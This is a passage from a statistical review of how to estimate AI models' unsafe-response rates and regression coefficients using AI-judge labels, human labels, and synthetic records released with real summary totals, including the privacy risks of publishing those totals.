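This is the least-squares slope from a regression of the human label on the judge label, divided by 1 + n/N. In the running example, about 15.4% of flagged responses and 0.1% of passed ones are unsafe, so the slope is 0.153 and λ* is 0.146. In the sample with 6 unsafe responses and 32 flags, the tuned estimate is 1.2 + 0.146 × (5.85 − 6.4), or about 1.12%.

Tuned PPI thus relies on a linear working model, in which the predicted human label is a constant plus λ times the judge label. Untuned PPI fixes the slope λ at 1, as if every flag were correct. The rectifier corrects the constant, which is the source of the bias, so a wrong slope reduces only precision. The loss can be large, though. As in the leaves example, a fixed slope gives a less precise estimate than human labels alone once it exceeds twice the best slope, and here 1 is more than six times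 the best slope.

With the best weight, the variance is

Var(Y)/n × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. This can't exceed Var(Y)/n, the variance with human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that √n times the error converges to a normal distribution even when λ comes from the same data, provided the estimated weight converges and n/N has a limit. Their abstract goes further and promises confidence sets that "always improve on classical intervals".

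Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, dispute that the guarantee always holds. It applies to large samples, but evaluators most want help when labels are scarce, and a small sample gives a poor estimate of the weight λ. Using the same labels to estimate the weight and the average introduces a small bias (about −0.03 points in the running example, with 500 labels) and tends to make the computed variance too low. Mani and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating the weight on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, swapping the halves and averaging the two results. They then calculate the exact variance for an unlimited judged set.

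For normally distributed data and a weight estimated without splitting, tuned PPI beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 500 labels that threshold is about 0.045, well below the example judge's correlation of 0.36. Splitting the labels raises the threshold only to about 0.064. But tuned PPI needs many more human labels when the outcome is yes-or-no and rare, because the slope then depends on a handful of unsafe responses. By the same variance calculation, with a 1% unsafe rate, the split version needs about 250 human labels before it beats the plain average. At 500 labels it reduces the variance by about 7%, roughly half of the 13% given by the large-sample formula.

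### Survey sampling reached the same formulas first

*PPI is the Difference Estimator*, by Reagan Mozer, compares the prediction-powered formulas with those of survey statisticians. Untuned PPI is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. Tuned PPI is the generalized regression estimator with the judge label as its only feature and λ as its regression coefficient. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues acknowledged the link to the difference estimator in 2023, but Mozer argues that most later researchers have missed how much they could borrow from survey statistics. Survey statisticians have long known, for example, that a fixed labelling budget gives a more precise estimate if raters label more responses from the groups where the prediction errors vary most.

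The two traditions treat different things as random. A survey statistician treats the 10,000 responses and their human labels as fixed, and only the choice of which 500 to label is random. The target is the unsafe share of those 10,000 responses. In the prediction-powered literature, the responses are random draws from a larger population, and the target is the unsafe rate in that population. An evaluator can use the survey version to describe a model's behaviour on one fixed benchmark, but needs the prediction-powered version to make a claim about new prompts of the same kind.

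Survey formulas also assume that the labelled sample is part of the judged set, whereas the standard prediction-powered formulas treat the two as separate. This explains the extra factor in λ*. Suppose the 500 labelled responses belong to a pool of 10,000, so that the other 9,500 have judge labels only. The survey formula takes the difference between the average judge label in the whole pool and in the labelled sample, and multiplies it by the full slope. The prediction-powered formula uses the average for the other 9,500 instead of the whole pool, and divides the slope by 1 + 500/9,500, which makes it 0.95 times as large. The two estimates are equal because the labelled responses make up 5% of the pool, which makes the difference in the survey formula 0.95 times the one in the prediction-powered formula.

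For untuned PPI the choice matters slightly. If the labelled sample is nested in a pool that is itself a random draw, the variance is

(1/n − 1/N) × Var(Y − Ŷ) + Var(Y)/N

Mozer's article has Var(Ŷ) in place of Var(Y), which seems to be a slip. If a judge passes every response, the estimate is the average of the human labels, which has variance Var(Y)/n. Only the formula above gives that variance. In the running example, nesting reduces the standard error of untuned PPI from 1.01 to 0.96 points.

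### Error-rate correction

The older approach to an imperfect test starts from the formula for the expected judge rate, q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Call that rate p and solve for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. The evaluator takes p from the judged set and estimates sensitivity and specificity from the labelled sample. If the judge flagged 5 of the 6 unsafe responses in the worked example and 27 of the 494 safe ones, then q₁ is about 0.833, q₀ is about 0.945, and the corrected unsafe rate is 0.49%.

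From the same data, the estimate is 1.2% using the human labels alone, 1.12% using tuned PPI, 0.65% using untuned PPI and 0.49% using error-rate correction. All four methods are approximately unbiased, so the spread reflects the noise in the less efficient ones.

Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies every error in the numerator, and the magnification grows without limit as the judge's labels approach random guessing. Even with a good judge, a low unsafe rate is hard to estimate. The specificity estimate comes from about 495 safe responses and has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the unsafe rate.

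Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples with randomly chosen labels, tuned PPI has the lowest variance, untuned PPI the next lowest and error-rate correction the highest, unless the judge is perfect. Tuned PPI also matches the maximum-likelihood estimate, which fits θ, q₀ and q₁ jointly to all the data. This helps explain why error-rate correction does badly, since it uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and makes no direct use of the share of responses that raters called unsafe, the most direct evidence in that sample. The ordering does not include the estimate from human labels alone, which did better than both untuned PPI and error-rate correction in the running example.

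Lee and colleagues know that their estimator can have a higher variance, but defend it because it remains valid when the labelled sample and the judged set have different unsafe rates. Suppose 1% of the judged set is unsafe, and an evaluator builds a labelled sample that is half unsafe in order to see enough unsafe responses. In that sample the judge flags 47.5% of the responses and the humans flag 50%, so the rectifier is +2.5 points and PPI gives 8.35% on average. Error-rate correction gives 1%, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how many unsafe responses there are.

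The judge's error rates may well depend on which kinds of unsafe responses are in the sample. A sample enriched with blatant cases will make the judge look more sensitive than it is, and then error-rate correction also fails. If the evaluator knows each response's selection probability, inverse-probability weighting makes PPI valid again without any assumption about the judge. Lee and colleagues' argument is strongest when the labelled sample came from somewhere else and those probabilities are unknown.

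### Why a line is enough for yes-or-no labels

The best use of a judge label is to replace it with the average human label among responses that received it, E[Y | Ŷ]. Chen and colleagues show that an estimator built on this average, plus a correction from the labelled sample, has the smallest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without further assumptions. A yes-or-no judge produces only two such averages, so a straight line fits them exactly and tuned PPI reaches this minimum variance.

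Judges often rate harm on a scale, and a line may miss the average human label at some scores. For example, the unsafe share might stay near zero for scores of 1 to 3 and then jump. The linear version is still valid, but a curve through the averages would do better.

One of Chen and colleagues' simulations illustrates how large the improvement can be. The judge gives each item a score of 1, 2 or 3 with equal frequency, and the true outcome varies around a different mean for each score, with variance 1. In the most extreme case, the means are 1, 2 and 9. With a very large judged set, the variance per human label works out to 9 for untuned PPI, 3 for tuned PPI and 1 for an estimator that learns the three means separately. An evaluator using tuned PPI, which fits a line, would therefore need three times as many human labels as one using the separate means to get the same precision. When the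 means are 1, 2 and 3, the line is correct and all three methods perform equally well.

### The same judge at 1% and at 50%

The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for human labels on 500 randomly chosen items and judge labels on a separate set of 10,000. The judge has the usual sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%.

| Method | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
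| Human labels alone | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| Untuned PPI | 1.01 | 1.32 |
| Tuned PPI, best weight | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| Error-rate correction | 1.18 | 1.50 |

When 50% of responses are unsafe, every method that uses the judge clearly improves on the human labels alone, but at 1% only tuned PPI helps, and only slightly. The judge makes errors at the same rates in both columns, but the squared correlation ρ² between its labels and the human ones falls from about 0.72 to about 0.13, because most of its flags are false when unsafe responses are rare. With an unlimited judged set, tuned PPI is as precise as using 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone. This factor is about 3.6 at an unsafe rate of 50% but only 1.15 at 1%, where the judge's labels on the remaining responses add as much precision as about 75 more human labels.

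More judge labels hardly reduce the standard error. At 1%, increasing the judged set from 10,000 to a million responses lowers it from 0.417 to 0.415 points. Increasing the number of human-labelled responses from 500 to 2,000 lowers it to 0.21.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Perhaps a cleverer correction could save more labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that it can't, at least for yes-or-no labels and random sampling. No unbiased estimator that sees only the two kinds of label has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. The savings therefore depend entirely on ρ². They then show that ρ² is at most one half, so that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, if

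0.5 ≤ agreement rate ≤ the evaluated model's score

The agreement rate is the share of responses to which the judge and human give the same label, and in a safety test the model's score is the share of its responses that are safe. Dorner and colleagues summarise the condition as a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. That summary suits a quiz, where the judge and model attempt the same questions, but in a safety test the condition depends mostly on how rare unsafe responses are. A judge that labelled every response safe would have an agreement rate equal to the model's score, so the condition covers any judge that agrees with the humans no more often than that. Even a very capable judge can easily meet it when unsafe responses are rare.

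At an unsafe rate of 1%, the judge in the example agrees with the humans on 94.95% of responses and the model's score is 99%, so the condition holds. The factor is 1.15, well below the limit of two. At 50%, agreement is 92.5% and the score is 50%, so the theorem does not apply, and the factor is 3.6. For this judge, the condition stops holding at an unsafe rate of about 5%, and the factor first exceeds two at about 8%.

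Dorner and colleagues show that an unbiased judge can have any agreement rate with human labels from 50% up to just below 100% and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. For instance, if 1% of responses are unsafe, a judge that flags 1% of all responses at random would agree with the humans 98% of the time. The unsafe rate it reports would be correct, but its labels would carry no information about which responses are unsafe.

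In experiments with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. The reduction stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict increased the reduction somewhat.

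The limit does not apply to sampling designs that use the judge to choose which responses people read. In the earlier design that sent raters a larger share of the flagged responses, 500 human labels gave a standard error of about 0.21 points. Random sampling from the same pool would need about 1,800 human labels for that precision, so using the judge reduced the number of labels needed by well over half. Dorner and colleagues expected only modest gains from stratified sampling, and the design tends to miss unsafe responses that the judge passed. Still, when unsafe responses are rare, a judge seems more useful for choosing what to label than for adjusting the average afterwards.

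### Regression coefficients

Evaluators often want to know how the unsafe rate varies with features of the prompt, such as its length or language. They might regress the human label on those features, and the straight line is again a working model. Its coefficients β are well defined even if the true relation is curved, because they describe the best-fitting line in the population. They solve the score equation

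E[X(Y − X′β)] = 0

where X is the list of features, including a constant. In words, the residuals from the best line are uncorrelated with every feature. With human labels for only some responses, the evaluator replaces this with

average of X(Ŷ − X′β) over the judged set + average of X(Y − Ŷ) over the labelled sample = 0

The expected value of the left side is E[X(Y − X′β)] for any judge, because the terms with Ŷ cancel, as they did for the mean. If X contains only the constant, the solution is the ordinary PPI estimate.

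Multiplying the judge's errors by the features matters because a judge can be less accurate on some prompts than on others. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 1% in every language, but the judge flags 5% of safe responses in English and 9% of safe responses in other languages. A regression on judge labels alone would estimate an unsafe rate about four points higher in other languages. Subtracting the judge's average error from every label would not change that difference. The corrected equation removes the difference because it includes the average of the judge's error times the language indicator.

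Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic extend the normal approximation to these coefficients and to logistic regression, with a sandwich-type variance and a tuning weight as before. The original version of PPI required testing every candidate value of the logistic coefficients separately, which is infeasible with more than two or three features. Zrnic and Candès prove a similar result for cross-fitted predictions and state that the regression model need not be correct.

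Wei and Zhu found that predictions generally improved precision less for regression coefficients than for averages. A judge may predict the human label quite well overall and still provide little information about how the unsafe rate varies with prompt length once the regression includes language and topic.

In the linear case, the corrected equation has an explicit solution:

β̂ = (average of XX′ over the judged set)⁻¹ × [average of XŶ over the judged set + average of X(Y − Ŷ) over the labelled sample]

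The human labels enter this formula only through the average of XY, which has one number per feature. That average and the corresponding averages for the judge labels and the features are enough to compute β̂ without the individual labelled responses, but the standard errors require more information.

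## A theorem for AI-generated records released with real-data summary statistics

Since the human labels enter the regression only through the average of XY, someone could compute the coefficients from the right totals without reading any conversations. This would help with outside audits, where a laboratory may want an auditor to study when its model gives unsafe responses but be unable to share its users' conversations. The laboratory could train a generative model on those conversations and share synthetic ones instead. Protecting this sort of privacy is the original reason for making synthetic data, according to *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026).

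Keret and Shojaie study a data holder who has n real records, each with features x (including a constant) and an outcome y, and who releases m synthetic records. The analyst wants the coefficients β of a generalised linear model, in which the expected outcome is some curve μ applied to x′β. In logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, μ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x′β)), and in Poisson regression, the usual choice for counts, it is the exponential function. If the analyst fits the model to the synthetic records alone, the error of the coefficients shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. To fix this, Keret and Shojaie propose that the holder also release two sets of totals from the real data, X′X and X′y.

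### Why estimates from synthetic records converge slowly

Some loss of precision is unavoidable. Suppose a data holder trains a generator on n = 500 real records and draws m = 1,000,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic records' average is very close to the generator's own average, but the generator's average is still subject to the sampling error of the 500 real records. The textbook standard error leaves out this error and is too small by a factor of √(1 + m/n), which is about 45 here.

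Multiplying by that factor repairs the interval only if the generator's own errors shrink at the root-n rate. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, tested this on simulated clinical datasets with five variables and between 50 and 5,000 patients. They trained several generators on each dataset and drew as many synthetic patients as there were real ones. If an estimate's standard error shrinks like 1/nᵃ, root-n convergence means a = 0.5. Generators built from correctly specified parametric models came close to this. For CTGAN, a neural network designed for tables, a was 0.40 for average age and 0.19 for the share of patients receiving a therapy. At 0.19, halving the error takes about 38 times as many real records, compared with four times as many under root-n convergence.

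Logistic coefficients had a different problem. With CTGAN, the spread of the estimated effect of age on death shrank at nearly the normal rate as the sample grew, but the average estimate was about 96% too small with 50 patients and 98% too small with 5,000. The generator had almost entirely lost the relationship, and more data did not restore it.

The likely cause is that a neural generator balances bias and variance to do well on one overall criterion, and that balance is wrong for most of the averages and coefficients an analyst might want. In a census dataset, with 5,000 real and 5,000 synthetic people, nominal 95% intervals for average age contained the true value 12% of the time, and the correction factor raised this only to 13%. CTGAN dates from 2019, and the study did not include diffusion models or language models. Decruyenaere and colleagues predict that those models will have the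 same problem, because they also optimise a single criterion.

### Debiasing by somebody who holds the generator

In *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, the same group (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a repair that shifts the generator's output and leaves the generator unchanged. For an average, the holder draws a very large synthetic sample, perhaps a million records, to find the generator's own average. The holder then subtracts this from the real average and adds the difference to every synthetic record.

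Correcting a regression coefficient, such as the effect of a therapy on blood pressure adjusted for disease stage, takes more work. For each real patient, the holder generates many synthetic patients at the same stage and averages their therapy and blood pressure. The holder uses these averages to work out how far the generator's coefficient is from the one in the real data. The holder then multiplies that error by how unusual each synthetic patient's therapy is for their stage, and adds the result to that patient's blood pressure.

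The table gives the estimated exponent a in their simulations, before and after the shift. TVAE is another neural generator for tables.

| Estimate | CTGAN, before | CTGAN, after | TVAE, before | TVAE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Effect of therapy | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

In a re-analysis of a large stroke trial, 7 of the first 15 intervals from unshifted synthetic data missed the true difference in death rates, and none did after the shift. The variance of a debiased estimate is proportional to 1/m + 1/n, so a very large synthetic sample gives about the same precision as the real data.

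Only somebody with both the generator and the real records can compute the shift, and they have to know which quantity the analyst will estimate. For regression coefficients, the generator must also be able to produce records with specified features. The approach is also slightly circular, because an analyst who uses a million shifted records to estimate an average recovers the real average, which the holder could have sent as one number. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to synthetic data generally, arguing that a holder who knows the intended analyses could run them and share the results or the summary statistics.

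Keret and Shojaie's release falls between those two. The laboratory must fix the outcome and features in advance, but the auditor still chooses the model. X′X and X′y contain the totals for every subset of the features, so with 20 features the auditor can choose among more than a million combinations and fit a logistic or Poisson curve to any of them. The auditor can use squares, interactions and subgroups only if the laboratory included them as features.

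### An equation without synthetic outcomes

With the real records in hand, an analyst would find the logistic coefficients by solving

X′y/n = (1/n) Σ xᵢ μ(xᵢ′β)

The outcomes appear only on the left side, which the laboratory releases. The same property makes prediction-powered logistic regression easy to compute, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in *PPI++*. The right side depends only on the features, but because μ is a curve, no short list of totals is enough to compute that side for every β. The auditor therefore uses the synthetic records to estimate it. If μ were a straight line, the right side would be (X′X/n)β, and the auditor would not need the synthetic records.

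Keret and Shojaie take a small detour through linear regression. They compute the least-squares coefficients from the real totals,

γ̂ = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

and then solve, over the synthetic records x̃,

(1/m) Σ x̃ⱼ (x̃ⱼ′γ̂ − μ(x̃ⱼ′β)) = 0

The line's prediction x̃′γ̂ stands where the synthetic outcome would normally be, and the synthetic outcomes drop out altogether. The line is the misspecified model of the paper's title, but its residuals are still uncorrelated with every feature, which means E[xy] = E[x(x′γ)], where γ is the slope vector in the population. The logistic coefficients satisfy E[xy] = E[xμ(x′β)]. Subtracting one from the other gives

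E[x(x′γ − μ(x′β))] = 0

so the gap between line and curve averages zero, and still does after multiplication by any feature. An analyst who knows the wrong line and the distribution of the features can therefore work back to the right curve.

For example, suppose the only feature is the number of times a user repeats a request the model has refused, and the log-odds of an unsafe response are −4 + 1.5 × repeats. Each repeat then multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

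| Repeats | Share of conversations | True unsafe probability | Line's prediction | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.5% | −1.3 |
| 1 | 30% | 7.6% | 12.0% | +4.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 26.9% | 23.6% | −3.3 |

The line is wrong in every row, but the gaps weighted by the shares sum to zero, and so do the weighted gaps multiplied by the number of repeats. Solving the equation gives 1.5.

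### Alignment, and where the outcome enters

Synthetic features won't have exactly the same averages and correlations as real ones. Before solving, Keret and Shojaie therefore adjust them by a step known as whitening and recolouring. The analyst subtracts the synthetic mean from each record, multiplies by a matrix that makes the features uncorrelated with variance one, multiplies by a second matrix that gives them the real covariances, and adds the real mean:

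x* = x̄ + S^(1/2) S̃^(−1/2) (x̃ − mean of x̃)

S and S̃ are the covariance matrices of the real and the synthetic features. Because the features include a constant, the analyst can compute x̄ and S from X′X. After this step, X*′X*/m equals X′X/n exactly.

The linear part of the estimating equation now simplifies:

(1/m) Σ x*ⱼ x*ⱼ′ γ̂ = (X*′X*/m)(X′X)⁻¹X′y = (X′X/n)(X′X)⁻¹X′y = X′y/n

The least-squares step cancels out, so the equation again sets X′y/n equal to an average over synthetic features. All the information about the outcome enters through X′y. A laboratory could therefore delete the verdicts from its synthetic conversations, or replace them with random ones, and the auditor would get the same coefficients.

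This algebra seems to conflict with Remark 1 of the paper, where Keret and Shojaie consider putting X′y/n into the equation directly but prefer the least-squares form because it is more efficient. The two forms can't differ in efficiency if they are identical, but the remark makes sense for unaligned synthetic records. In the direct form, the auditor averages the whole curve over the synthetic records, so any chance excess of persistent users among them shifts the estimate. In the least-squares form, the auditor averages only the gap between line and curve, so most of the effect of that excess cancels. In the example, the true probability has a standard deviation of 9.5 points across conversations and the gap has one of only 3.0, so the noise from drawing synthetic records has about a tenth of the variance in the least-squares form. Exact alignment gives the same reduction because it makes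 the part of the curve that a line can follow match the real data.

### What the theorem assumes

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) points out that any valid method has to assume or learn something about how synthetic data relate to real data. Most of what Keret and Shojaie's theorem assumes about that relationship is in Assumption 3. After alignment, the synthetic features have the right means and covariances, but their distribution may still have the wrong shape. If so, the gap between the line and the curve won't average to zero over them. Assumption 3 requires the resulting bias to be of order 1/√n and roughly normal around zero, given the estimates from the real data. The variance of this bias, multiplied by n, is the matrix A₂.

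Suppose a generator in the running example produces 40%, 40% and 20% of conversations with zero, one and two repeats, where the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Alignment moves the values to about −0.13, 0.91 and 1.95. These are not possible counts, but their mean and variance are now correct. The skewness is still too low, so the estimated coefficient comes out at 1.65 instead of 1.5, however many conversations the auditor draws. Assumption 3 allows such an error as long as it shrinks at the root-n rate when the laboratory trains on more real records. If the generator keeps producing 40% where it should produce 50%, the theorem no longer applies.

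This assumption is uncomfortably close to one that Decruyenaere and colleagues found to be false for several other averages. CTGAN's shares, for example, converged at a rate of 0.19. The assumption is still much weaker than trusting the synthetic data outright, because alignment removes errors in means and covariances and the outcome no longer depends on the generator. The remaining errors matter less the more closely a line follows the curve. The auditor can't check the assumption, but the laboratory can check for large violations by comparing the average gap on its real records with the average gap on the aligned synthetic ones. Keret and Shojaie's simulations support the method in the settings they tried.

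### The variance and the bootstrap

Under these assumptions, √n(β̂ − β) converges to a normal distribution centred on zero. Three errors contribute to its variance. The real totals vary from sample to sample, the synthetic records vary around their generator, and the generator varies around the truth. If the three are uncorrelated, the variance of β̂ is approximately

H⁻¹ [Var(x(y − x′γ))/n + A₁/m + A₂/n] H⁻¹

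Here A₁ is the variance of x(x′γ − μ(x′β)) across synthetic records, and H is the average of μ′(x′β)xx′, where μ′ is the slope of the curve μ. H converts an error in the equation into an error in the coefficients. Increasing m shrinks only the middle term toward zero. The other two terms shrink only as n grows, so drawing a billion synthetic conversations from a generator trained on 500 real ones gives the auditor roughly the precision of 500 real ones.

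With 10,000 human-labelled conversations and negligible generator error, the standard error of the coefficient in the example is about 0.054. Ordinary logistic regression on the real records gives almost the same value, so using the misspecified linear model loses very little precision.

The auditor can't compute the first term from X′X and X′y, because it depends on squared residuals, but can estimate it roughly from the synthetic records. A consistent estimate is enough, because a small error in the variance slightly changes the interval's width but not its center.

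Keret and Shojaie give a bootstrap as an alternative to the formula. It repeatedly redraws the real-data estimates with their approximate sampling error, solves the equation again each time, and takes the standard error from the spread of the solutions. The second step of the printed algorithm is worth checking before programming it, because it gives the covariance of x where one would expect the covariance of an average, which is smaller by a factor of n. A₂ is difficult for any bootstrap to capture because one synthetic dataset contains no direct evidence of how different the generator would have been if the laboratory had trained it on another sample. Retraining the generator many times would show this, at some expense.

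### Human, judge and corrected labels in X′y

Keret and Shojaie don't discuss AI judges. Their y is an outcome the data holder has measured. The extension to judge labels below is derived from their equation but isn't in their paper.

Suppose a laboratory gives an auditor synthetic conversations along with X′X and X′y, and the auditor wants to know how the unsafe rate depends on features such as the number of repeats. Most of the answer follows from the algebra. The auditor can learn from the synthetic conversations how common the features are, and the labels used to compute X′y determine what the coefficients mean.

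If human raters labelled the real conversations, y is the human label and the theorem applies without changes. The n in root-n is the number of human-labelled conversations used to compute the totals.

If a judge supplied the labels, the equation stays the same, but the auditor's estimate converges at the root-n rate to the wrong number. Suppose the judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones, regardless of the number of repeats. Its probability of flagging a conversation is then 6.5%, 11.4% and 27.9% for zero, one and two repeats. These probabilities no longer lie on a logistic curve, because false flags keep them from falling below 5%, and the best-fitting curve has a coefficient of about 0.87. The auditor would conclude that each repeat multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 2.4, when the true factor is 4.5. With 10,000 judge labels, the 95% interval for the coefficient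 runs from about 0.79 to 0.95. This error occurs even though the judge is equally accurate on every kind of conversation.

The third possibility is to correct the judge's totals with a random sample of human labels. Let N be the number of conversations with judge labels Ŷ, and n the number in the labelled sample. In place of X′y/n, the laboratory releases

c = (1/N) Σ xŶ over the judged set + (1/n) Σ x(Y − Ŷ) over the labelled sample

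The second sum is the correction from prediction-powered regression, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also use in their algorithm for logistic regression. It does not involve β, so the laboratory can compute it once, before the auditor chooses a model. In the example, the judge's averages are 12.3% for the labels and 0.146 for labels times repeats. The expected corrections of −3.7 percentage points and −0.015 bring these to 8.6% and 0.130, their values under human labels, and return the coefficient to 1.5.

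Keret and Shojaie's variance no longer holds, because c combines averages from two samples of different sizes. If the samples are independent and the laboratory trained the generator on the judged set, the middle part of the formula becomes

Var(x(Ŷ − x′γ))/N + Var(x(Y − Ŷ))/n + A₁/m + A₂/N

This also requires Assumption 3 to hold given the corrected totals. N and m are easy to increase, which leaves the second term, where n is again the number of human labels. The laboratory would also have to publish an estimate of Var(x(Y − Ŷ)), because the auditor can't estimate it from synthetic records unless the generator has learned human and judge labels together. Even then, the auditor would be relying on the generator to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

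The table compares large-sample results for the coefficient on repeats, with negligible error from the synthetic features.

| Labels behind X′y | Coefficient it converges to | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on 500 conversations | 1.50 | 0.24 |
| Human labels on 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| Judge labels on 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Judge labels on 10,000, corrected with 500 human labels | 1.50 | 0.32 |
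| The same, with the best tuning weight | 1.50 | 0.20 |

As before, the plain correction does worse than the 500 human labels alone because it counts every flag in full. With a tuning weight of about a third, adding the judge labels improves on the human labels alone. Of the rows that reach 1.50, the one with 10,000 human labels is by far the most precise and the most expensive.

### A model with only an intercept

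An auditor who wants just the overall unsafe rate can leave out every feature except the constant. Each x is then 1, X′X is the number of conversations, X′y is the number of unsafe ones, and the estimating equation reduces to

X′y/n = μ(β)

The estimated unsafe rate μ(β̂) is therefore X′y/n, whatever the synthetic conversations contain. The line fits perfectly, so the gap is zero for every record, and A₁ and A₂ are also zero. Keret and Shojaie's theorem does not strictly cover this case, because its Assumption 2 requires a positive-definite matrix, but the ordinary theory of averages does.

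If X′y is computed from human labels, the auditor's estimate is the plain average of those labels. Judge labels give the raw judge rate, with all its bias, and corrected labels give the untuned prediction-powered inference estimate.

This result is disappointing for outside audits, because an auditor who calculates the unsafe rate from the synthetic conversations only gets back the rate the laboratory put in. The auditor also cannot tell from these conversations whether an AI judge or a person produced the labels, or whether the raters read a random sample. The laboratory would have to document both, and somebody with access to the real conversations would have to check the documentation.

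### How private are the totals?

The arrangement is meant to protect the people in the real records, so X′X and X′y must be safe to publish. Keret and Shojaie argue that such summary statistics are compatible with privacy. For continuous features, a good reason to agree is that infinitely many tables have the same X′X.

Yes-or-no features are more of a problem. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2026) treats recovering a table of zeros and ones from its X′X as an integer programming problem. The attacker looks for whole numbers that reproduce the published totals, and can recover the records except for their order. The search gets harder very quickly as the number of features grows, which offers some protection but no guarantee. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning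 frameworks*, warn about covariances in systems where hospitals or other sites share statistics instead of records.

When a feature is rare, the summary statistics can reveal an individual record without a clever attack. Suppose one feature is an indicator for Icelandic, and only one conversation in the data is in Icelandic. The indicator's diagonal entry in X′X is the number of Icelandic conversations, which is one. The rest of that row lists the conversation's other features, and the matching entry of X′y is its label. A laboratory would at least have to merge or drop such categories.

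Releasing X′y carries another risk when an attacker already knows the features, because each entry is then a linear equation in the unknown labels. Twenty equations reveal little about 10,000 labels, but if the laboratory describes each of 500 conversations by 1,000 numbers from a language model, the attacker will usually have enough equations to solve for every label. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, 2012) shows that such attacks also work on releases that don't look linear, including the error rates of classifiers, when the holder publishes the same statistic for many combinations of features. Kulynych and colleagues say that sufficiently accurate answers to too many questions about a dataset destroy its privacy, and that even all the pairwise counts can be too many. When the features are yes-or-no, X′X is exactly the table of those counts.

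The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that the published numbers would look much the same with or without any one person's data. In the 2026 federated-inference paper's simulations, moderate noise brought the chance of recovering a whole table close to zero. Keret and Shojaie's theorem uses exact totals, which don't have this guarantee. If the totals are noisy, the variance has to include the noise. How much this increases the variance depends on the scale of the release. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 on a count of 100 unsafe conversations out of 10,000 is as large as the sampling error and doubles the variance of the estimated rate. On a count of 10,000 out of a million, the same noise adds about 1%.

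## Simulations and re-analyses with hidden human labels

The theorems hold in large samples, but they don't establish whether, for example, 200 human labels are enough. Researchers check this in settings where they know the right answer. Some simulate data with an unsafe rate or coefficient they chose. Others take fully human-labelled real data, hide most of the labels, and count how often the confidence intervals contain the value computed from the full set of labels.

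### Artificial data

Keret and Shojaie tested their method for synthetic records on simulated "original" datasets of 200 or 500 records with 19 features. They trained a generator on each dataset, drew as many synthetic records as the original contained, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The generators were ADS-GAN, a neural network, and synthpop, which builds decision trees. The table shows the ADS-GAN results for one Poisson regression coefficient, whose true value is 0.9.

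| Data used | Average estimate, 200 records | Average estimate, 500 records | Standard deviation, 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.174 |
| Synthetic records and real totals (new method) | 0.899 | 0.906 | 0.184 |
| Synthetic records alone | 0.228 | 0.227 | 0.235 |

The synthetic records alone recovered about a quarter of the effect, and increasing the number of original records from 200 to 500 didn't help. The new method did almost as well as an analysis of the original records. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.0% of repetitions with 200 records and 94.6% with 500. In another test, with synthpop and 20,000 original records, the new method was more precise with 500 synthetic records than the plain analysis with 20,000. The plain analysis also still had a noticeable bias.

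Keret and Shojaie also looked for violations of Assumption 3, which requires the generator's remaining bias to shrink at the root-n rate and to be roughly normal. They trained synthpop on n records, with n between 200 and 20,000, and drew 500,000 synthetic records each time so that the drawing added hardly any noise. If the assumption holds, the mean squared bias multiplied by n should level off as n grows. It did for logistic regression and for Poisson regression with bounded features. In a second Poisson setting, where some features had no upper limit, this product first fell and then rose for those features, and the bias was still not normal at 20,000 records.

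The estimates in that setting were still good with 200 and 500 records. The paper takes this as a sign of robustness, which may be too generous, because a bias that shrinks too slowly matters little while sampling error is large and dominates only once n is large. Good results at 500 records are therefore weak evidence for a laboratory with a million conversations. The check also left out ADS-GAN, which was too slow to retrain so often, even though neural generators were the ones that converged slowly in the earlier clinical simulations.

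Simulations of judge labels are simpler, because the researcher chooses only an unsafe rate and the judge's two error rates. Chen and colleagues generated datasets of 2,000 responses with true rates from 10% to 90%, and simulated judges with sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%. Human labels covered 1%, 5% or 10% of the responses (about 20, 100 or 200). For each combination, they generated 1,000 datasets and computed 90% intervals.

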